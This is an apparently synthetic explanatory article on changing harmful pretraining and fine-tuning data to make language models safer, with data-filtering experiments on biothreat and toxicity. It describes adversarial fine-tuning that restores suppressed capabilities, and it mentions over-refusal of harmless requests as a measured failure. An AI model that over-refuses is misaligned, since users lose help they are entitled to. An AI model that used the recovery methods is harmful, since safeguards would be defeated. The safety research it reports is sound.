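# Changing Harmful Training Data to Make Language Models Safer Without Making Them Less Capable

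## What is changed in the data, and what should survive the change

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time, and most of what it can do comes from the text its developer trained it on. Some of that text is harmful, such as instructions for crimes, abuse, and other people's private data. To make models safer, developers remove such text, rewrite it to explain the harm, turn it into an example of declining to help, or keep its reasoning while making the dangerous details vague. Each method removes different things along with the dangerous content, which affects what the model can still do afterwards.

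Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. Written out, training lowers the loss

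$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The formula has no term for truth or decency. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, trace much of the trouble with pretrained models to this: training rewards imitation of the data, so useful knowledge and undesirable content arrive by the same route.

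A model also learns behaviour by predicting text. Suppose a web page explains that banks confirm a payment by texting the customer a code. To predict the word "code" well, the model has to store something about how banks work in its weights. Now suppose that in a forum thread, one user asks for a way to cheat somebody and another gladly supplies one. To predict that reply well, the model has to give a high probability to a helpful answer after such a request. The thread therefore teaches the model a habit of helping with these requests, along with any facts in the reply.

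The next stage is fine-tuning, where most safety training happens. Developers train the model further on a far smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own outputs instead of giving it outputs to copy.

Large reasoning models get an extra round of training that makes them write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *FuSaR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes the output for a question $Q$ as $A(Q) = R + C$, where $R$ is the trace and $C$ is the response. A model can work through the harmful steps in $R$ and still decline to answer in $C$. Traces also serve as training data for other models, so a developer may have to treat harmful traces along with other harmful text.

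### Not knowing, and knowing but behaving well

A developer can want a model that does not know how to do the harmful thing, or can accept that the model knows and want it to behave well with that knowledge. The word "safety" covers both aims, but a treatment can serve one and do little for the other.

To keep a model ignorant of some subject, the developer has to separate the forget domain, which is the knowledge the model should lack, from the retain domain, which is the knowledge it should keep. Anwar and colleagues call models that would excel in some fields while staying ignorant of chosen others "savants". Changing the pretraining data is the obvious way to build one, since a model cannot store knowledge that it never had to predict in training.

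Fine-tuning mostly changes a model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reports the argument that safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses capabilities without removing them. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Safety Pretraining*, where they say that alignment is not unlearning. If they are right, somebody with access to the weights can recover the capabilities by adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training for that purpose. Even benign fine-tuning, on harmless data, can weaken the wrapper. This account probably doesn't hold in every case, since Anwar and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning gave a model new capabilities.

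A model that never learned a dangerous fact can still use it if somebody pastes it into the prompt or a search tool fetches it, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance*. They also speculate about when filtering should work. They suggest that scientific or engineering knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can hope to remove its sources. Propensities, such as a toxic tone or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, are harder to filter in their view because they need no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any data. Many harms fall between these two categories. Telephone fraud, for example, takes hardly any rare knowledge, and banks' own warnings contain most of it.

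A model that lacks knowledge of a topic may also make something up instead of saying it doesn't know. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) separates refusing for lack of knowledge from refusing for safety, which can look the same to a user. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that a developer who removes dangerous biology from pretraining data would still want to train the model to refuse questions about it. The paper suggests that the model can do this by telling familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, without understanding the danger.

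So the two aims are compatible, and developers combine filtering with safety training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example. The developer filtered out personal data and sexual and similar content, but left detection of specific harms for later. A developer who reports filtering the pretraining data may therefore have removed something quite different from dangerous knowledge.

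### One forum post, treated four ways

One invented example is a forum post about robbing bank customers by telephone. Its author explains that banks text a one-time code to approve a payment. The caller poses as the bank's fraud department, reports a theft in progress to make the customer both frightened and grateful, and then asks for the code. The post gives the caller's lines word for word, lists which personal details to mention, and recommends a time of day to call. It ends with a joke about how gullible old people are.

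The post contains five kinds of information. Its subject is telephone fraud against bank customers. Its facts include what the code does and whom the fraudsters impersonate. Its operating detail is the lines, personal details and timing that would let a reader carry out the fraud. Its order of reasoning is that fear leads to trust, and trust leads the customer to give up the code. Its moral stance is contempt for the victim.

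Filtering removes harmful documents, passages or tokens from the training data, or keeps the model from learning to predict them. Filtering whole documents would remove the example post entirely. A finer filter would cut the caller's lines and the timing but keep the explanation of bank codes. The developer can also leave the dangerous tokens in the data and drop their terms from the loss, so that they still serve as context but the model isn't trained to produce them.

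Rewriting, or recontextualization, replaces the post with a version that keeps its subject and facts but explains the harm. Maini and colleagues had a language model do this in several formats, among them podcasts, textbook chapters and conversations between parent and child, and they instructed it to make every sentence safe even out of context. In the format of a teacher's script, the post might become:

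> Today's topic is a kind of telephone theft that is upsetting because the thief pretends to be helping. The caller claims to work for the bank and says that somebody is stealing the customer's money. He counts on frightened people wanting to act fast. He is after the code that the bank sends by text message, which can approve a payment. The safe response is never to read such a code out to a caller, and to hang up and ring the number on your bank card.

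Refusal training uses examples in which the model declines a harmful request, with or without giving reasons. To make one from the post, the developer invents a user who asks for help persuading a bank customer to reveal a code. Maini and colleagues prescribe a format in which the assistant stays respectful throughout. It acknowledges the request without judging the person, says that it cannot help, briefly explains that the plan would rob somebody, and offers an alternative if there is one, which here might be advice on recognising such calls. A simpler version would contain only the request and a one-sentence refusal.

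Fuzzification replaces the dangerous specifics (names, quantities, steps) with general terms and keeps the line of reasoning. Chen and colleagues took the idea from data anonymization, where a custodian of records hides or generalises the fields that would identify a person. They apply it to the traces of large reasoning models and not to web pages, so the closest fit to the example is a model that has reasoned its way through the scam in answer to a user's question. The treated trace might read:

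> Someone poses as a representative of an institution the target trusts and reports a threat to the target's assets. Because the target is alarmed, they see the impostor as a source of protection and become less suspicious. They then hand over a security credential, which allows an unauthorised transaction.

The training example is $R' + \text{Reject}(Q)$, where $R' = \text{Fuzz}(R)$ is the reasoning rewritten in general terms and $\text{Reject}(Q)$ is the refusal that follows it.

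| Information | Filtered (whole post) | Rewritten | Refusal dialogue | Fuzzified trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Lost | Kept | Kept, in the user's request | Kept, in broader terms |
| Facts | Lost | Mostly kept | Mostly lost; a reason may carry one or two | Kept in general form |
| Operating detail | Lost | Removed | Removed | Replaced with general terms |
| Order of reasoning | Lost | Partly kept, as an explanation | Lost | Kept |
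| Moral stance | Lost | Reversed: condemns the fraud | Reversed: declines to take part | Contempt removed; the refusal adds disapproval |

The table describes ideal versions of a single post. A language model that rewrites millions of documents will sometimes drop facts it should have kept, or leave in a detail it should have removed. Deleting one post about telephone fraud also does not remove the subject from the data if thousands of newspaper articles about it remain.

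The line between operating detail and order of reasoning also varies with the type of harm. A fuzzified scam probably keeps more of its danger than a fuzzified recipe for something dangerous. The recipe depends mostly on its quantities and materials, so replacing them with general terms leaves a reader with little, whereas the order of persuasion is a large part of how a scam works.

### What each loss might cost

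The most obvious drawback of removing harmful data is that the model loses useful facts. A model that has read nothing about telephone fraud will be poor at warning a customer who describes such a call. History is a more serious case. Anwar and colleagues argue that a model should know about genocide and slavery, so a developer cannot simply discard text about them. They also warn that making a model ignorant of one area might weaken it more broadly. This could happen because a post about fraud also contains ordinary facts about banking and some rough psychology, which are lost when the post is removed.

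Lost practice in reasoning is harder to see. A model learns to predict each step of a trace from the steps before it, so a trace about a scam also gives it practice in working out what a frightened person will do next. Some safety datasets replace that reasoning with an explanation of why the request breaks the rules. Chen and colleagues object that such data do not analyze the malicious question itself, so the model cannot fully understand the question's logic and intentions. It is not obvious in advance how much this matters for harmless questions. Developers have plenty of harmless reasoning to train on, and could in principle make up the lost practice with mathematics.

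Fine-tuning can also harm a model by teaching it to stop reasoning early, before it uses knowledge that may still be in its weights. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a refusal dataset that pairs every harmful question with the same short reasoning trace and a flat refusal. Fine-tuning on such data makes the model more likely to end its trace almost immediately. If the dataset contains only harmful questions, nothing in the loss limits this habit to them, so the model may also stop early on a geometry problem that needs several hundred words of work.

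The other losses affect safety more than ability. Maini and colleagues argue that a model never trained on unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them, so removing the subject and any moral stance on it could make the model easier to manipulate. The developer wants to remove operating detail, though a bank's fraud investigator might find it useful.

### Three measures, and the ability they leave unnamed

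Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful output. *AutoRed* (2025), a paper on the automatic generation of such prompts, defines it in just this way. For $N$ prompts $q_i$ with outputs $a_i$, and a judge $J$ (usually another model) that returns 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(q_i, a_i).$$

A lower attack success rate indicates a safer model, provided that the prompts and the judge stay the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that do not measure the same thing. For a reasoning model, the rate also depends on whether the judge reads the reasoning trace or the response. Chen and colleagues compute a separate rate for each, so a model that gives harmless responses after harmful reasoning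 will do badly only on the trace rate.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model over-refuses when a customer asks whether a call from "the bank" was a scam and it lectures them on fraud instead of answering. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) checks for over-refusal with harmless prompts from the XSTest test set. Maini and colleagues use a judge that distinguishes full refusals from partial ones, in which the model declines and then answers anyway, and they count both.

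The safety tax is the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. Huang and colleagues coined the term for large reasoning models. It equals a model's accuracy on a reasoning test before safety training minus its accuracy on the same test afterwards. Anwar and colleagues had earlier discussed the related term "alignment tax", but preferred "safety-performance trade-offs", partly because "tax" suggests that anyone who accepts the loss will get alignment in return.

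The measured loss of capability depends on the test. Huang and colleagues use the mathematics problems in AIME24 and MATH500, and the doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in GPQA. Chen and colleagues use the easy and challenge sets of ARC, which contain multiple-choice science questions. A short trace is often enough for ARC, so a model could keep its score there while doing much worse on competition mathematics, and ARC results alone could wrongly suggest that its reasoning had survived. A claim that capability was preserved is therefore unclear unless it specifies the capability, the test and sometimes the user. For example, a developer who put fraud in the forget domain wants the model to score lower on questions about telephone fraud, but that lower score is a defect for a bank that wanted the model for its help desk.

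## Finding and removing harmful documents

Deleting whole documents is the bluntest way to treat harmful training data, but it has done fairly well in experiments on specialised scientific knowledge. The harder job is finding the documents. A pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of them, so the developer has to automate most of the search. The usual procedure is:

1. Define the target by writing down what the model should not know, including how to treat borderline cases.
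2. Label a sample of documents as harmful or harmless, using experts or a language model that follows written criteria.
3. Train a classifier on the labelled sample. This is a program, usually a small language model, that gives each document a score for how likely it is to be harmful.
4. Set a threshold for the score. A lower threshold catches more harmful documents, and more harmless ones too.
5. Remove every document that scores above the threshold.
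6. Replace the lost tokens with other text, or repeat some of the text that remains.
7. Train the model from scratch on the result.

Replacing the lost tokens also makes the experiment fairer. Otherwise, a filtered model might do worse than an unfiltered one simply because it was trained on less text.

### Why most of the deleted documents can be harmless

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, 1% of which are harmful. The developer's classifier flags 90% of the harmful documents (its recall) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful documents and 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones. If the developer deletes every flagged document, only about 15% of the 58,500 deleted documents are harmful.

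That last percentage is the classifier's precision. If $\pi$ is the harmful share of the corpus, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When $\pi$ is small, false positives make up most of the denominator. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 15% to 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 48%.

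A developer can get a similar improvement by running a slower, more accurate classifier over the flagged documents. It reads only 58,500 documents instead of a million, so the developer can use a larger model. If it also has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% on the documents it reads, precision rises to 77%. This is probably too optimistic, because the harmless documents that the first classifier flagged tend to resemble harmful ones, and the second will often flag them too. The last column of the table assumes a false-positive rate of 30% on them.

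| | Cheap classifier alone | Careful classifier added (5% false positives) | Careful classifier added (30% false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 9,000 | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Harmless documents removed | 49,500 | 2,475 | 14,850 |
| Harmful documents left in | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Precision | 15% | 77% | 35% |

Adding the second classifier leaves more harmful documents in the training data. The first classifier misses 1,000, which the second never checks, and the second wrongly clears another 900. A developer who mainly fears missing harmful documents might therefore use only the first classifier and accept losing more harmless ones.

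The effect of deleting harmless documents depends on which ones are deleted. Losing a random 5% of the web would hardly hurt a model, especially if the developer replaces the lost tokens. But false positives are mostly on subjects close to the target, so a filter for biological weapons will delete far more ordinary virology than cooking. Missed harmful documents may be less of a problem than they seem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which studies filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents, reports that this filtering can work with noisy labels if the developer spends enough compute on pretraining.

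### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered for biology

O'Brien and colleagues followed this procedure in *Deep Ignorance* (ICLR 2026). They wanted a model that lacks "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning biology knowledge that is close to what a weapon-maker would need but is fairly harmless in itself. To measure it, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. One question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Because they used an existing test, they didn't have to decide which biology knowledge is acceptable, but they acknowledge that a real developer would.

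WMDP also comes with 24,453 scientific papers that contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology, which O'Brien and colleagues used as labelled examples. A web corpus also contains lectures and news articles, and a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same knowledge there. They therefore had a Llama model (one of Meta's open language models) rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also had a larger Llama model label about 75,000 web documents.

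Their first filter, which needed little compute, was a blocklist, a list of words and phrases that a program looks up in each document. A Llama model extracted technical terms from the proxy papers, and 6,178 remained after further checks. Some are narrow, such as "subgenus sarbecovirus", but others are broad, such as "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies". Documents with two or more of these terms went on for further treatment. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents passed without further treatment.

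The careful filter was a version of ModernBERT, a small text classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It read long documents in chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. The threshold was set at 0.0105 because deleting too much was preferred to deleting too little, so a document could be removed if the classifier gave just over a 1% probability that one chunk was unsafe.

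O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how accurate these filters were on the actual training data because labelling enough of it was too difficult. On a labelled test set, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, but more than a third of that set was proxy material, and the share on the web is surely much smaller. Another of their filters allows a rough estimate of the blocklist's precision on the training data. The blocklist and ModernBERT together, with the ModernBERT threshold at 0.5, removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, against 8.42% for the blocklist alone. If 0.94% is about the true share of proxy documents, then about 11% of the documents the blocklist removed were proxy documents, which is somewhat worse than the 15% in the worked example.

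The deleted documents shown in the paper are consistent with this. Even with ModernBERT checking the documents that the blocklist flagged, the filter removed a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a cancelled college basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering. The two Covid-related removals are easy to explain, since the pandemic put medical vocabulary into articles about almost everything, but the removal of the programming question is harder to explain.

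The filtering took little compute compared with training. Training one model took about $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, and the most compute-intensive version of the pipeline added $2.62 \times 10^{20}$, or 0.83%. Generating synthetic examples to train the classifier took about half of this extra compute. A developer could reuse the classifier, and a larger model trained on the same corpus would need no more filtering, so filtering would probably add a smaller percentage at the scale of commercial models.

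### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model, with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from the web. The last 50 billion were for annealing, a late stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality data, which here included many scientific papers and worked instructions. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, so they repeated some documents for the models trained on filtered data.

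Their main comparison is between a strong and a weak filter. Both used only the blocklist on the pretraining documents and removed 8.42% of them. On the annealing data, the strong filter again used only the blocklist and removed 9.36%, while the weak filter also used ModernBERT and removed 4.96%. The documents removed by the weak filter were replaced with ones that the blocklist had flagged but ModernBERT had approved, which kept up the proportion of scientific text.

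The table gives percentages of correct answers. In the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, the prompt lists four options. The cloze version omits them, and the researchers measure the probability the model gives each answer separately, then compare the results. Random guessing would score 25% on both versions. The other columns are tests of general ability: exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag).

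| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |

The filtered models score near chance on the cloze questions but 9 or 10 points above chance on multiple choice, so "near-random performance" describes only the cloze results. Clues in the answer options may explain part of the difference, although O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested whether the filtered model scored lower than the unfiltered one only because it was less familiar with the multiple-choice format. After extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one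 both gained about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

The general benchmark scores barely changed, except that the strongly filtered model scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU. The weakly filtered model has a higher average than the unfiltered one, almost entirely because of LAMBADA. This gain should not be credited to the filter, because the LAMBADA score seems to shift by several points for unrelated reasons. The paper reports the unfiltered model's score as 47.1% in one place and 51.9% in another.

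These were also weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped scaling up once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio set. Llama 3.1 8B, a public model of about the same size, reaches 72%. The knowledge may be easier to remove from a model that has only a modest amount of it than from a stronger one.

### Attempts to put the knowledge back

Filtering is most attractive for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining tend to disappear within a few hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, where each step is one update to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on the WMDP proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took around 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models withstood this better than models protected by post-training methods.

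Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also left the filtered models' proxy scores unchanged, but it soon undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. This fits the "wrapper" account of safety training, since the filtered models had less hidden knowledge for further training to uncover.

Ten thousand steps is still not very many. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good data to be the bottleneck instead, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. That cost offers some protection, but it would not stop a well-funded attacker, or anyone at all once a suitable dataset is in circulation.

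The resistance also seems to arise only when filtering removes knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a small model that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Compared with its unfiltered counterpart, the model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning and much easier to corrupt with prompts containing examples of compliance with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues had also found that training only on the safest text made attacks succeed more often. The telephone-fraud post holds little rare knowledge, so a developer who deletes it should not expect the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found in biology.

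O'Brien and colleagues tested whether false information would work even better than missing information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, rewrite the proxy papers with errors in them, then mixed these versions into the annealing data of a filtered model. The false papers did no better than filtering alone, and on several tests they raised the model's proxy score, which they were meant to lower. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the model exploit clues in the questions, and that errors invented separately for each paper never added up to a coherent false belief.

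The main limit of the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is that a model can still use the missing information when it is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by taking 1,000 abstracts from the proxy papers and having Claude write a question on each. Models answered the questions either "closed-book", from what they had learned, or "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well on the open-book version. They could still read a biology paper and use the information in it, which suggests that the filter left their general skills intact.

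How much this limit matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues note that somebody with a search tool could find the same documents without a model, so the model may add little. That seems right when the user wants a single fact, but less so when the model has to understand and combine twenty papers. Adding circuit breaking made open-book answers harder to get, but no defence they tested held up against fine-tuning and open-book prompting together.

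### Anthropic's 33%

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. (This is a different Chen from the first author of *FuSaR*.) They put more work into comparing detectors, and tried six classification methods:

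- They fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples, guided by a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful.
- They gave such a constitution to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked it to flag violations. They tried two versions of the text.
- They compared how well two models predict a document. If a model specialised in weapons content finds it much more predictable than an ordinary model does, the document is probably about weapons.
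- They trained a very cheap classifier that looks only at words and pairs of words.
- They searched for the names of dangerous things and measured how densely they occur.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for scoring the detectors, so they generated some. They had Claude answer harmless science questions from MMLU, and had a version of Claude without the usual refusals answer questions from WMDP. The prompted Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1.

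The base-rate problem applies to these high scores too. A classifier with 96% recall and a 4% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.96 on a test set that is half harmful, but its precision is about 20% on a corpus that is 1% harmful.

Running Sonnet over a whole corpus would have been too expensive, so Chen and colleagues scanned everything with the small model and tried Sonnet as a second check. This combination looked like the best filter by F1 score, but using it slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions. They suggest this happened because real web documents differ from Claude's synthetic answers, and because a short written definition of harm misses distinctions that a model can learn from examples. Adding a search for dangerous names did not consistently help either. The small fine-tuned model worked best by itself, so developers can't choose a filter from classifier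 scores alone and have to compare models trained on the filtered data.

They then pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data with the same number of examples. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Scores for prose, code and MMLU showed no significant drop. Anthropic's summary nevertheless reports a 33% reduction, because it counts only the accuracy above the 25% that a guesser would get:

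$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33.$$

This calculation is reasonable, since a model can't lose the part of its score that comes from luck. But it makes a drop of 2.9 percentage points sound large and makes the result sensitive to noise. Each accuracy has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, and if those are standard errors, the 33% has a standard error of roughly 5 or 6 points.

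The same calculation puts the results of *Deep Ignorance* on a scale comparable to Anthropic's. The closest match to Anthropic's test is the full multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, before O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions with obvious clues.

| Experiment | Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Drop in points | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | WMDP, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 33% |
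| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | WMDP-Bio, all multiple choice | 52.8% | 39.9% | 12.9 | 46% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | WMDP-Bio, all multiple choice | 52.8% | 41.2% | 11.6 | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 11.9 | All of it |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3% | 26.8% | 9.6 | 84% |

The effect in *Deep Ignorance* is about four times as large as Anthropic's in percentage points. Much of that gap exists because its unfiltered model scored higher to begin with, and the multiple-choice results are much closer as a share of above-chance accuracy. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, described Anthropic's results as similar to his own. That seems fair for the direction of the effect but a bit generous for its size. Anthropic also did not test adversarial fine-tuning, so its experiment doesn't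 confirm the finding that matters most for open-weight models.

### Can a filter be precise enough for science?

Biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can serve medicine and weapons. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question how well a developer can target only the harmful part, and researchers disagree about the answer.

The pessimistic view is that filtering fails however much the developer removes. If she removes only text that is directly about weapons, the model still learns the underlying virology and chemistry, and a capable model may be able to work out much of what is missing. If she removes the underlying science too, the model becomes far less useful to people working on vaccines or antibiotics. Search tools weaken even a successful filter, because the model can look up what was removed. A developer who worries about this needs another safeguard, such as a classifier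 that monitors conversations, and if that works well, the filter may not be worth using.

Anthropic's own results provide some support for this. When Chen and colleagues made their filter more aggressive, performance fell mainly on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, which test the harmless knowledge closest to what the filter was meant to remove.

An optimist could reply that nobody has tried very hard yet. A fairly crude filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced cloze accuracy to chance and lowered the MMLU score by less than 2 points. Better classifiers should have fewer false positives, and a developer can replace deleted papers with safe ones from the same field. She could also train a general model on the filtered corpus, then continue training a copy on the deleted science and offer that copy to registered biologists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper version of this, in which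 only trusted users' models can search a database of dual-use information. This would work because a filtered model can still use information that appears in its context. And the argument that monitoring makes filtering redundant doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor a model running on someone else's computer.

I̶t is difficult to settle this with the existing tests.

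O'Brien and colleagues used the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU to check that harmless biology knowledge had survived. They left out virology and medical genetics because those overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That makes sense for measuring damage to neighbouring subjects, but a dual-use filter would do most of its harm in specialist virology. Their weak filter deleted papers including a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease and a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients. Neither experiment tested whether a filtered model could still help the people who write such papers.

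The worry that stronger models will fill in the gaps left by filtering is also untested at the largest scales. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found evidence against it in smaller models, where filtering became more effective as models grew over a hundredfold range. The case for filtering looks good for a small open-weight model, but it is unproven for a large model with search tools, and testing such a model on textbook-style questions probably can't prove it.

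### Filtering a fine-tuning set

Developers can also filter fine-tuning data, where the harmful share can be much higher than in a pretraining corpus, for instance when a company fine-tunes a chatbot on social media conversations. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) proposed an early filtering method, SAFT, which needs hardly any labelled examples.

SAFT uses the model's own internal representation of each training example, a list of numbers called an embedding. Choi and colleagues subtract the average embedding from each one, which gives a vector $z_i$ for example $i$. They then find the direction $v_1$ along which the examples are most spread out:

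$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i \langle z_i, v \rangle^2.$$

The score of an example is $s_i = \langle z_i, v_1 \rangle^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction. They remove every example that scores above a threshold. The method assumes that harmful examples are unusual and lie further from the average than harmless ones. This isn't guaranteed, so they use 100 labelled examples to choose the threshold and the number of directions.

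The tests of SAFT used sets of 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, of which 10% to 30% were harmful. When Llama 2 (a 2023 chat model) was fine-tuned on a full set with 25% harmful pairs, it gave harmful responses to 39.9% of test questions. Filtering the set with SAFT first reduced this to 28.8%. Deleting the same number of examples at random reduced it only to 37.9%, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right examples. The benefit of choosing was less clear on a second dataset, where the harmful share was unknown. SAFT lowered the rate from 18.7% to 14.8%, but random deletion alone lowered it to 16.3%. Random deletion may have helped because Llama 2 had already had safety training, and fine-tuning on fewer examples disturbed that training less.

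SAFT did this with a weak detector. When 30% of the examples were harmful, its best version found 59% of them with 54% precision, which implies a false-positive rate of about 22%. That is tolerable for a set of 3,000 examples with 900 harmful ones. On the million-document corpus with 1% harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would delete more than 200,000 harmless documents, and fewer than 3% of the deleted documents would be harmful.

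Choi and colleagues report that SAFT did not make the model less helpful, but they measured helpfulness by how closely its responses resembled reference answers. Adding harmful data hardly changed that score, which was 0.511 after fine-tuning on only harmless examples and 0.504 when 30% of the examples were harmful. A measure this insensitive to changes in the training data could easily miss a loss of reasoning ability.

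## Removing passages and tokens instead of whole documents

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or delete each one in full. A long public-health report may contain only one paragraph that a developer wants to remove, but in *Deep Ignorance* one suspicious chunk was enough to remove the whole document. If the filter instead keeps a document because most of it is harmless, any harmful paragraph in it stays in the training data.

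In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford measured how common such mixed documents are, using medical text as their example. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. If the flagged documents are of average length, deleting them discards non-medical text equal to about 9% of the corpus and still leaves medical sentences scattered through the rest.

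A model can learn from those leftovers. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was trained on English documents and learned some basic French from the occasional phrases quoted in them.

### Deleting a token or masking its loss

Take the sentence "Thieves call at noon posing as banks", and suppose the developer considers the time of day to be operating detail. She could cut "at noon", or put a neutral marker in place of each word. She could also leave the words where they are and mask their loss, which means dropping their terms from the sum that training tries to lower:

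$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for a token the developer wants to suppress and 1 for every other token. The table treats each word as one token and uses invented probabilities.

| | Thieves | call | at | noon | posing | as | banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability $p$ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| $-\log p$ | 3.91 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.22 | 1.39 |
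| $m_t$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary loss is 16.12 and the masked loss is 10.82. Training on the masked loss does not train the model to predict "at noon" after "Thieves call". But the model still reads those words when it predicts "posing", so it can learn about them from how they help predict later words. Replacing those words with a neutral marker prevents this, but the model then has to learn from a sentence with two gaps.

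Whether this leftover learning is welcome depends on the developer's aim. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) wanted it. They continued training OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on 4 billion tokens, including about 212 million from Reddit documents that a toxicity filter had rejected. The model trained normally on all these tokens wrote more toxic text than any of the others. The model trained with masked loss wrote less of it, and its internal states were also better for telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The original OLMo, which had seen none of these documents, wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising it.

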